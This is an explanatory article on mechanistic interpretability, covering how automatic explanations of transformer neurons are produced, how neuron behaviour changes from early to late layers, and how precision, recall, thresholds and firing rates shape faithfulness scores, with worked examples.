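# How faithful automatic explanations of neurons are at different depths of a transformer language model

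## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what makes an explanation of it faithful?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants run on such networks. Each network contains many thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron responds strongly to some inputs and weakly or not at all to others. Researchers now use programs and other language models to write a short description of what each neuron responds to, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

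A description of this sort is useful only if it is faithful, meaning it matches what the neuron does. "What the neuron does" can mean either which inputs it responds to or how its response changes the model's output, and a description can be right about the inputs but wrong about the effect on the output.

### From token to activation

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between the tokens' vectors, while the MLP works on each vector separately. Each part adds its results to the vectors it reads. Early layers are near the input, and later layers are near the output.

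The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. One neuron computes

activation = *f*(**x** · **k**)

Here **x** is the token's vector as it reaches the block, and **k** is the neuron's list of weights, set during training. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *f* is a simple non-linear function; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the output of *f*, as does most of the literature on explanations.

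Suppose vectors had three entries instead of a thousand or more, and let **k** be (1, 0.5, −1). For a token with the vector (2, 1, 0), the dot product with **k** is 2 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, which is also the activation. For a token with the vector (0, 1, 2), the dot product is 0 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron detects vectors that point in roughly the same direction as **k**.

The block processes each token separately, so a neuron gives one activation per token. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count three activations for the sentence "I love dogs", one for each of the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They list prefixes instead of single words because the vector at "dogs" can already hold information about the words before it.

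Each neuron also has a second list of weights, **v**, through which it acts on the rest of the model. The block's output is the sum of all these lists, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

output = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**v**ₙ

So **k** determines when a neuron responds, and **v** determines what it then adds to the token's vector. A layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all. GPT-2 XL, which later sections often discuss, has a total of 307,200.

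Neurons are singled out among the numbers a transformer computes because the function *f* acts on each one separately. Without *f*, one could rotate the whole set of values, undo the rotation in the next step, and get the same output, so no single value would have special standing. Because *f* prevents this, Ferrando and colleagues infer that individual neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. This isn't guaranteed, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things are the standard counterexample.

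### Why a later neuron can draw on more context

Every occurrence of "bank" enters the model with the same token vector, whether the text is about rivers or loans. Without attention, later layers would also represent the word the same way in both contexts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention, can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn little beyond which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

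Attention changes the vector at "bank" by adding information from the tokens before it. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weighted mix of information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current token's vector. In "The canoe drifted until it touched the bank", a head may add information from "canoe" to the vector at "bank". The two vectors in the worked example, which gave activations of 2.5 and 0, could therefore belong to the same word in two different sentences.

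Since attention precedes the feed-forward block, even a neuron in the first layer receives input that has been through one round of this mixing, which can reach any earlier token within the model's range. But the information gathered in that round is crude, while neurons in later layers can use what earlier layers have computed. Suppose the model splits the name of a river, Severn, into two fragments. In the first layer, each fragment's vector still holds little more than the fragment, so attention can't yet carry the information that a river was mentioned to "bank". Once an early layer has joined the fragments into a name, and perhaps marked it as the name of a river, attention in a later layer can carry that result to "bank".

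A neuron near the output may still respond to one particular word. This is possible because the original token's contribution stays in the vector the neuron reads unless some layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

In GPT-type models, attention reads only the current and earlier positions. In "the bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank", so no neuron's activation at "bank" can depend on "river", in any layer.

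### How people and programs write explanations

The usual way to explain a neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest (its top-activating examples), and summarise what those passages have in common.

Geva and colleagues did the second step by hand. They drew 10 neurons at random from each of the 16 layers, retrieved the 25 sentence prefixes from the model's training text that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. For example, the prefixes for one neuron in layer 6 were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases". The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, but between a fifth and a third of the prefixes fitted no pattern.

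That procedure took an expert's time for each of 160 neurons, which made automation attractive. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do the summarising and produced a sentence for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Neuron to Graph, a method from the same year, represents a pattern of tokens as a graph instead. When Feldhus and Kopf surveyed the field in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (October 2025), most automatic methods for neurons still used a model to summarise top-activating texts.

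Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input, but the recipe assumes that there is one thing to summarise. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread and reports that methods which write an explanation in a single pass explain them poorly. A popular account of their origin, the superposition hypothesis, is that models store more concepts than their vectors have entries, so concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

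Some researchers explain the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that these features were on average easier to explain than neurons. The advantage now looks smaller. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on both in five models and found similar scores, with autoencoders slightly ahead in some respects and neurons in others.

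### An explanation as a claim about all inputs, and only those

To check a label such as "military bases", one has to turn it into a claim that could be false. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treat an explanation as the set of texts that fit its description. The explanation is correct if the neuron fires on all of those texts and no others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) similarly require a good explanation to distinguish inputs that strongly activate a unit from those that do not.

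A hypothetical neuron shows how the two halves of the claim can fail. It fires only on the word "bank" when it means a riverside. The table compares three explanations of this neuron on six short texts, each ending at the token being considered.

| Text | Neuron | "the word *bank*" | "the phrase *river bank*" | "*bank* meaning riverside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They picnicked on the river bank | fires | firing | firing | firing |
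| The canoe drifted until it touched the bank | fires | firing | no firing (miss) | firing |
| Anglers lined the muddy bank | fires | firing | no firing (miss) | firing |
| She took out a mortgage with the bank | silent | firing (false positive) | no firing | no firing |
| The robbers fled from the bank | silent | firing (false positive) | no firing | no firing |
| The canoe drifted until it touched the shore | silent | no firing | no firing | no firing |

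The explanation "the word *bank*" is too broad. It covers every text on which the neuron fires, but it also covers two on which the neuron doesn't fire, and these are false positives. The explanation "the phrase *river bank*" is too narrow. The neuron fires on the phrase, but it also fires twice without it, and these two firings are misses. The third explanation makes neither error. False positives lower precision and misses lower recall, so the studies in later sections report both measures.

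The same method could have produced all three explanations. If the top-activating examples are all riverside texts, "the word *bank*" fits every one of them, because the sample includes no texts about lenders, where the neuron stays inactive. If the phrase "river bank" produces the highest activations, the narrow explanation also fits the whole sample, because the texts about the canoe and the anglers rank too low to be included. Leo Gao, who co-wrote the GPT-4 study, noticed that its explanations tended to be too broad, and using only top-activating examples does little to prevent that. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want explanations to be tested on different texts from those that produced them, and the test texts must include cases that could expose each kind of error.

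Three further choices affect the verdict, and none of them concerns the neuron itself.

A study must first decide what level of activation counts as firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, as do Feldhus and Kopf in their definition, whereas other studies count only the top few per cent of activations. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had an activation above zero on a typical input. The average neuron in such a layer is therefore above zero on a similar share of inputs, which is far too much text for a description as specific as "*bank* meaning riverside" to cover. A narrow explanation of such a neuron can be accurate for strong activations but very inaccurate for weak ones. In newer models such as Llama 3, the activation is the product of two terms, one of which can be well below zero. A neuron can therefore also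 have a strongly negative activation, and a study has to decide whether that counts as firing.

An explanation in ordinary English may also fail to pick out a definite set of texts. Huang and colleagues cite one that GPT-4 wrote, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and ask whether it covers the question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is vague in the same way, since it is unclear whether pizza dough or lasagne counts as "related to" pizza. A pattern of tokens does pick out a definite set, but it may be hard to write one that expresses "meaning riverside".

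The last choice is how much of the text the judge reads. A person who sees all of "the bank of the river" will take "bank" to mean a riverside and record a miss if the neuron doesn't activate there. But the model had processed only "the bank" at that point. A fair test judges the token by what precedes it, as is done for the six texts in the table.

### Matching the firing and matching the effect

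Even if the third explanation passes every such test, it describes only the input side, **x** and **k**. Whether the model uses the neuron to handle the riverside sense of "bank" depends on **v** and on what later layers do with it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored their explanations mainly on the input side, and OpenAI acknowledges this gap. In its example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count of sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be true either way.

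To find out whether the model relies on a neuron, we have to change the neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace one neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt has 2000 in place of 2023. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. We could test the invented neuron the same way. We could copy its activation from the canoe sentence into the model at "bank" in the mortgage sentence, and see whether the predicted continuation shifts from repayments towards water and reeds. If the prediction doesn't change, the neuron may respond to the riverside sense without the model relying on it, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

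Barez and colleagues require both kinds of match to tie a neuron to a concept. In their example, a neuron for "blue" should activate strongly at the word "blue" and stay close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should push the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. Most studies test only the first part, so a good score in them is evidence about when the neuron activates but not about how it affects the output.

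Evidence about effect is also harder to get, and a successful test is stronger evidence than a failed one. Huang and colleagues count a single task in which the swap works as predicted as strong support for an explanation. A failed swap only lowers confidence in the explanation, since the neuron may matter in a task nobody has tried.

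## Do early neurons respond to particular tokens and later neurons to broader concepts?

Later neurons can use what earlier layers have computed, but they don't necessarily do so. The common view is that neurons near the input respond to particular words or word fragments, while later neurons respond to topics and situations that many different words can express. Some researchers now take this for granted. For example, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) cites it as a finding of earlier work.

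If early neurons respond to particular tokens and later neurons to broader concepts, a list of tokens should explain early neurons better than late ones. Explanation scores may then fall with depth because the neurons change, however good the method is. Using those scores as evidence that neurons change in this way would be circular. Independent evidence comes from people who read the texts that activate neurons, programs that count the tokens on which neurons fire, and calculations on the models' weights.

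### What people saw in the top-activating texts

The graduate students who described 160 neurons for Geva and colleagues also labelled each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 of the 16-layer model, and the prefixes often shared their last word. For one neuron in layer 1, they all ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. For one neuron in layer 16, the prefixes were about television programmes but ended in different words.

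The sample was small, only one student judged each neuron, and the two labels overlap. The military-base neuron in layer 6, for example, counted as both shallow and semantic.

In a second test, which needed no human judgement, Geva and colleagues took 1,600 neurons, 100 from each layer, and the 50 prefixes that activated each one most. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random one from each prefix and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting "substitutes" from the end of a prefix should remove most of the activation of a neuron that responds to that word, but a neuron that responds to television as a topic should stay active because the rest of the prefix is still about television. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which fits the common view that later neurons respond to broader concepts. But both tests used only top-activating texts, so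 they show little about what the neurons do at weaker activations.

### Why early layers would join fragments into words

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". "Social security" is always at least two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone.

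Later layers can use a name like "Harvard" or the river name "Severn" only after an earlier layer has joined its fragments, so it makes sense for the joining to happen early. Attention can bring information about "Har" to the position of "vard", where a neuron whose input weights match the combination will then fire.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the work of early neurons "de-tokenization". They found an early neuron that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which is split into the tokens "Trend" and "ing". Three other early neurons fire on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English verb. In the middle layers they found more abstract neurons, including one that fires only on numbers that count people.

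These examples come from models that the team at Anthropic built to have readable neurons. They replaced the usual non-linear function with one in which large activations suppress smaller ones in the same layer. In ordinary models, they had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons. Their account of the layers comes from browsing models with 16 to 64 layers, and they call it very preliminary. Some of the team also judged 660 neurons in a blind test, but it compared types of model, not layers.

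A 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues suggests why ordinary early neurons are so hard to interpret. In seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the neurons that best predict a given property of the text. They tested more than 100 properties, including the presence of 21 compound words. For each compound, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from other word pairs sharing one of its words.

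When run on far more text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of a six-layer model (layers are numbered from 0) responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 texts that activated it most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 texts would have mistaken it for a detector of one German word fragment.

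Polysemantic neurons can identify a phrase together, even though each responds to several phrases. There are far more phrases than neurons, but only one phrase of a given length can end at any one token. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to a different set of other phrases, so the sum of the three activations is reliably high only for "social security". Patterns in the weights suggest that this sharing of neurons between phrases is much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

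An early neuron can therefore be hard to explain even when each thing it responds to is one exact phrase, because the full list of phrases may be too long and varied to summarize in a sentence.

### What counts of neurons show

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, relied only on counting when neurons fired, which they defined as having an activation above zero. They ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on diverse text. Many neurons in the first half of the network did not fire once in more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. The second half of the network had hardly any such neurons.

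Some of the early neurons that did fire were token detectors, meaning that they fired at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens (five at most) was present, and that those tokens accounted for at least 95% of their firing. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, a small minority given that a single layer of that model has over 35,000 neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Token detectors extend past the first two layers. Each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, mostly different from those covered by earlier layers, and together the layers cover more than 10,000 tokens.

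Voita and colleagues attribute the contrast between the model's two halves to how many things each half has to represent. The number of words and short phrases is limited, so a large model can have neurons dedicated to many of them. Fine distinctions of meaning are too numerous for each to have its own neuron, so later neurons have to represent several at once. The Pythia results show the opposite pattern, with the most sharing in early layers and neurons that appear to be dedicated in the middle layers.

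The two studies may have measured different things. Single tokens are few enough to have their own neurons, while the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited. The models also use different non-linear functions, and the one in the OPT models sets weak activations exactly to zero. Both studies found that early neurons respond mainly to tokens and short phrases. It is still unclear how many unrelated tokens or phrases a typical early neuron responds to.

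The OPT model with 350 million parameters doesn't follow this pattern. It has no silent neurons, and its early neurons respond to more than just a few tokens. It rescales its vectors after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other OPT models rescale them before each block. This design choice may determine whether early neurons respond to only a few tokens.

Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors only in the first half of the layers, so their count can't show whether the second half has any. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) covered all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. They compared five copies of the model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in every copy. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others,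 averaged the four correlations and subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons would reach. The result exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons.

The researchers inspected many of these neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them by kind. The table shows the kinds of neurons whose position in the network the researchers describe.

| Kind of neuron | What it responds to | Where in GPT-2 Medium (layers 0 to 23) |
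|---|---|---|
| Single-token | one word or part of a word | mostly layers 0 and 1 |
| Position | how far the token is from the start of the text | mostly layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous-token | the token just before the current one, for example one that contains a comma | most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Grammatical | negation, plurals, verb forms | no particular part of the network |

The first and third rows fit the common view, since neurons that depend on the previous token come after neurons that depend only on the current one. The last row conflicts with it, because the grammatical neurons aren't clustered near the input, where they should be if early layers handled grammar and later layers handled meaning.

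They also found many neurons that respond to topics, such as places in Canada, but topics are hard to test for automatically, so the tests probably missed many broad neurons. The 1,253 neurons are just over 1% of the total and were easier to interpret than most, so the other 99% may be arranged differently across the layers.

### Broad context in the middle layers, and in the first

The clearest examples of broad neurons come from the 2023 Pythia study. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a whole passage being in a certain language, programming language or type of document, and found most of them in the middle layers. One, in layer 6 of a 16-layer model, responds to the word "return" only in programs written in Go, though many other programming languages use the word. When the researchers set a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction error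 on French text rose by 8%, with little change on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, doing the same to one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

The researchers call these neurons seemingly dedicated to one thing because they could not rule out rare exceptions. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on their test data. But a count of all its activations showed that fewer than half were on titles and the rest were on section headings. The test data had too few headings to reveal this.

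Neurons that respond to broad context can appear in the first layer as well as in the middle of the network. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, that respond to astronomy, religious writing, program code or British spelling.

A first-layer neuron can do this because six attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a long stretch of the preceding text, and their attention depends only weakly on which words are there. Their output is close to a weighted average of the recent words. A neuron that reads this average in effect gives each word a small positive or negative score and adds up the scores. For neuron 704, words such as "colour", "whilst" and "BBC" have positive scores, while "color", "Texas" and "baseball" have negative ones. In a text with enough British or Australian vocabulary,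 the total raises the neuron's activation even when the current word is "the".

Gibson calculated the scores from the model's weights and a single sample text, so the neurons' descriptions don't depend on a collection of top-activating examples. Neuron 704 was not active on the sample text. On 1,000 other texts, the calculated totals had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contributions to the neurons. The method was less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words like "the" and "of", including the Bible.

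These neurons are a minority of the layer. A post on the same method, *positional kernels of attention heads*, reports that about 100 of the 3,072 neurons were above the chosen threshold. Gibson held the current word fixed at "the", so some of these neurons may respond to the current word as well as the surrounding text.

Gibson's result shows that "broader" can mean either drawing on a longer stretch of text or responding to something more abstract. Neuron 704 draws on hundreds of words but requires only a weighted word count. The middle-layer neuron in *Softmax Linear Units* appears to distinguish whether a number in a sentence refers to people or pounds, which a weighted word count could not do reliably because it ignores word order. That kind of abstraction probably needs several layers.

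Even the word count depends on attention running before the neuron. In the Pythia models, attention and the feed-forward block in the same layer run in parallel, so a first-layer neuron receives only the current token. A neuron like 704 therefore can't exist in these models before the second layer.

Position neurons respond to where a token is in the text, so they don't fit on a scale from tokens to concepts. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found ten neurons that each fire at certain distances from the start of the text, whatever the words are. Together they cover every position the model can handle. Larger OPT models track exact position less closely. More position neurons appear after the first third of the network, though their patterns are weaker.

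### What newer models add

The detailed studies used models released up to 2023. More recent work covers newer ones, but it asks narrower questions.

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looked for neurons that follow the structure of phrases and sentences in six models. The method presents phrases and sentences at regular intervals and checks whether a neuron's activation rises and falls at the same rate. In Gemma these neurons were concentrated in the early layers, but in Llama and GLM they were mostly in later ones. As in GPT-2 Medium, there seems to be no standard depth for grammar. The peak share of such neurons ranged from 27% in Gemma to 4.5% in Llama 3.1.

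Training can change the early layers too. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the lowest layers of Llama behaved much as the common picture predicts. In a task that required identifying which person a sentence refers to, 2,821 neurons responded strongly to descriptive adjectives and similar words. In a number puzzle, over 1,000 responded to numerical or technical content. In masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right, far fewer early neurons were active in any one category, and they tended to respond to broad cues about the text's genre.

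Evidence from September 2026 fits the common picture better, though it concerns tokens' vectors rather than neurons. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that in early layers, a geometric property of a token's vector strongly indicates whether the token is a grammatical word such as "the" or a content word such as "river". The correlation appears in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, reaching as high as 0.8 and weakening with depth.

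On average, therefore, early neurons respond to narrower features and later neurons to broader ones, and this pattern best describes the step from the first layers to the middle ones. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, found the same tendency when they measured how much context neurons need. Several studies also place a change near the middle of the network. Geva and colleagues found that semantic patterns become dominant at layer 10 of 16, Voita and colleagues found the silent neurons almost entirely in the first half, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) cites further similar results.

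A single neuron's depth is much weaker evidence about what it responds to. About 3% of the neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small respond to broad context, and grammatical neurons can appear at any depth. Of these studies, only the one by Geva and colleagues had people classify a random sample of neurons from every layer, and it used a single model trained on Wikipedia.

### Whether the last layers break the pattern

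The last layers of a language model partly turn ideas back into tokens, because the model has to finish by predicting a particular token, so neurons don't become steadily more abstract all the way to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this process "re-tokenization". One last-layer neuron in a model they examined fires on the fragment "st", much as a first-layer neuron might, and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" one fragment at a time.

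Gurnee and colleagues used the neurons' output weights in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium to see which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. From about halfway through the network, neurons that promote a specific set of tokens, such as years, became steadily more common. At the very end, there was a sudden shift towards neurons that make such a set less likely. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

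The last layers don't simply return to single words, however. The television neuron that Geva and colleagues' students described, for example, was in the last of the model's 16 layers. Geva and colleagues also checked how often the token that a neuron promotes most is the one that comes next in its top-activating text. The share was close to zero up to layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%. This is thousands of times more than chance, but the tokens still didn't match for the great majority of neurons.

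Many late neurons are tied to a narrow set of next tokens but fire across a wide range of preceding text. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that the neurons that make years less likely are active far more often when the next token is a year. They think these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. A year can follow "in", "since", "born" or an opening bracket, so a list of the tokens on which such a neuron fires would be long and look miscellaneous. The short explanation "a year may come next" would describe the neuron, but someone who reads only the text up to the firing token could easily miss it.

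## How are the precision and recall of an explanation measured?

Researchers measure precision and recall by checking, for each piece of text, whether the neuron fired and whether the explanation predicted that it would. The results depend on which texts they choose, how high an activation must be to count as firing, and how they turn the explanation into predictions. An explanation with the same error rates in two tests can have a precision of 0.99 in one and 0.14 in the other.

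### From test texts to a score

The most direct test uses a random sample of ordinary text, but such a sample may contain very few firings. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand does not fire at all in most passages of 500 tokens. Many researchers therefore choose texts on which they know the neuron fires. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) randomly split each neuron's 20 top-activating texts in half, built an explanation from one half and tested it on the other. Huang and colleagues looked for each kind of error separately. To find false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron activates and asked GPT-3.5 whether the words there fit the explanation.

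The next step is to set the threshold above which a neuron counts as firing. Foote and colleagues divide each activation by the neuron's highest activation in the model's training text, and count anything above 0.5 as firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing.

The explanation then has to yield predictions. A graph or a pattern can be run as a program, but a sentence has to be interpreted, usually by another language model. In some studies, this model estimates the activation on each token. In others, it rates how closely a text is related to the explanation, often from 0 to 3, as *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model's mistakes then count against the explanation. When Huang and colleagues checked their test sentences by hand, over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved features such as spelling, because GPT-3.5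 has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so they used a program for explanations of that kind.

Precision and recall also depend on whether predictions are scored for each token or for whole texts. Suppose the neuron fires on "bank" in "They walked from the shore to the bank", but the explanation predicts firing only on "shore". This counts as one false positive and one false negative when scored by token, but as a correct prediction when scored for the whole sentence.

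The last step is to count the outcomes. The hypothetical neuron fires on "bank" only when the word means a riverside, but a program might explain it as "places near water". In an invented test of 1,000,000 tokens, the neuron fires on 1,000. Using the explanation, the judge model correctly predicts 800 of these firings, but also predicts firing on 4,995 other tokens, such as "shore", "beach" and "lake". It misses the other 200 because the preceding words didn't mention water, so it misread those riverside banks as lenders.

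| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts firing | 800 (correct) | 4,995 (false positives) |
| Explanation predicts no firing | 200 (misses) | 994,005 (correct) |

The scores follow from these counts:

precision = 800 / (800 + 4,995) = 0.14

recall = 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.24

The ordinary average of 0.14 and 0.80 is 0.47. F1 is much lower because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a high recall can't make up for a very low precision.

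Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this depends on whether the explanation is treated as a prediction about the neuron, as it is here, or the neuron is treated as a detector for the concept in the explanation. In the second case, false positives become misses, so the two measures trade places. Readers need to check which meaning each paper uses before comparing figures across papers.

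### How the threshold moves the result

Suppose the "bank" neuron's highest activation is 10. The neuron's activation exceeds 5 on the 1,000 riverside banks and is slightly above zero on another 99,000 tokens of many kinds. Of the 4,995 tokens that looked like false positives, 1,000 are among these weakly activating tokens.

With a threshold of half the maximum activation, precision is 0.14 and recall is 0.80, as before. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the explanation correctly predicts 1,800 of the 100,000 firings. Precision rises to 0.31 and recall drops to 0.02, although neither the neuron nor the explanation has changed.

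If the predictions stay the same, lowering the threshold cannot reduce precision, because every token that counted as firing before still does. Recall usually falls, so an explanation can have low recall at a threshold of zero and still describe the neuron's strong responses well.

The first threshold also has a weakness, because the maximum comes from a single token. If one odd piece of text raised the "bank" neuron's activation to 25, the threshold would rise to 12.5, and the neuron would no longer count as firing on any of the ordinary mentions of riverside banks.

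Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this by counting a fixed share of the highest activations, such as the top 5%. But a fixed share treats every neuron as if it fired equally often. For the "bank" neuron, 5% of the test would be 50,000 tokens, so a perfect description of its 1,000 strong responses would have a recall of 0.02. The researchers tried different shares on a small set of neurons and kept the one that worked best for each metric, but concluded that it is hard to find a single share that suits all neurons.

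### Why precision falls when firing is rare

Precision depends on how often the neuron fires as well as on how often the explanation is wrong. Let *r* be recall, *f* the false-positive rate (the share of silent tokens on which the explanation predicts firing) and *p* the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires. Precision is then

P = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The term *rp* is the share of all tokens on which the explanation correctly predicts firing, and *f*(1 − *p*) is the share on which it wrongly predicts firing. In the example, *r* is 0.8, *p* is 0.001 and *f* is 4,995 / 999,000, or 0.005. The explanation is wrong on only one silent token in 200, but there are 999 silent tokens for every firing, so the false positives outnumber the correct predictions by six to one. For a precision of 0.9 at the same recall, the explanation could be wrong on only about one silent token in 11,000.

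Suppose researchers test the same explanation on 1,000 firing tokens and 1,000 silent ones. At the same error rates, it predicts 800 of the firings and makes 5 false positives, so its precision is 800 / 805, or about 0.99.

The table shows how several measures change when only the share of firing tokens varies. The correlation is between the neuron's actual and predicted firing, each coded as 1 for firing and 0 for silence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen firing token gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half.

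| Tokens on which the neuron fires | Precision | F1 | Correlation | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.898 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.976 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.995 |

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is useless for a neuron that fires rarely. "Places near water" has an accuracy of 99.5% on the million tokens, but the explanation "this neuron never fires" would score 99.9%. For the same reason, a high score on silent tokens is weak evidence that an explanation is good. In the first version of their paper, Foote and colleagues report scores separately for firing and silent tokens. For the "bank" neuron, precision and recall on silent tokens would both be above 0.99, and only the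 scores on firing tokens would show how poor the explanation is.

The formula also matters for comparing layers. Suppose neurons fire on 1% of tokens in one layer and 0.1% in another, and the explanations in both layers have a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.005. Precision would be 0.62 in the first layer and 0.14 in the second, entirely because the neurons fire at different rates. A difference in precision alone is therefore not evidence that one layer's explanations make errors more often.

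Researchers can still estimate precision correctly from a balanced test if they correct for the sampling, which Oikarinen and colleagues recommend when labelling is expensive. Each of the 1,000 silent tokens in the balanced test stands for 999 silent tokens in the full text, so the 5 false positives stand for 4,995 and precision goes back to 0.14. However, the corrected figure is imprecise because it depends on so few errors. Another sample of 1,000 silent tokens might contain 2 false positives or 9, which would give a corrected precision of 0.29 or 0.08.

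### What top-activating examples hide

Top-activating texts are a poor test of an explanation for the same reason that they are a poor basis for one. The top-activating texts of the "bank" neuron are unlikely to mention lenders, so the explanation "the word *bank*" could get a precision close to 1 even though it wrongly predicts firing when "bank" means a lender. Such a test can reveal only false positives that occur in the same kind of text as the strongest firings. For example, it could show that "places near water" wrongly predicts firing on "shore".

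Adding a few random texts hardly helps, as Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If both years are equally common in the test, precision is 0.5. Now test the explanation on five top-activating texts and five random ones, the mix behind the scores for GPT-4's explanations. If a share *n* of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

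1 − (1 − *n*)⁵ ≈ 5*n*

If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of such tests, the explanation can get a perfect score.

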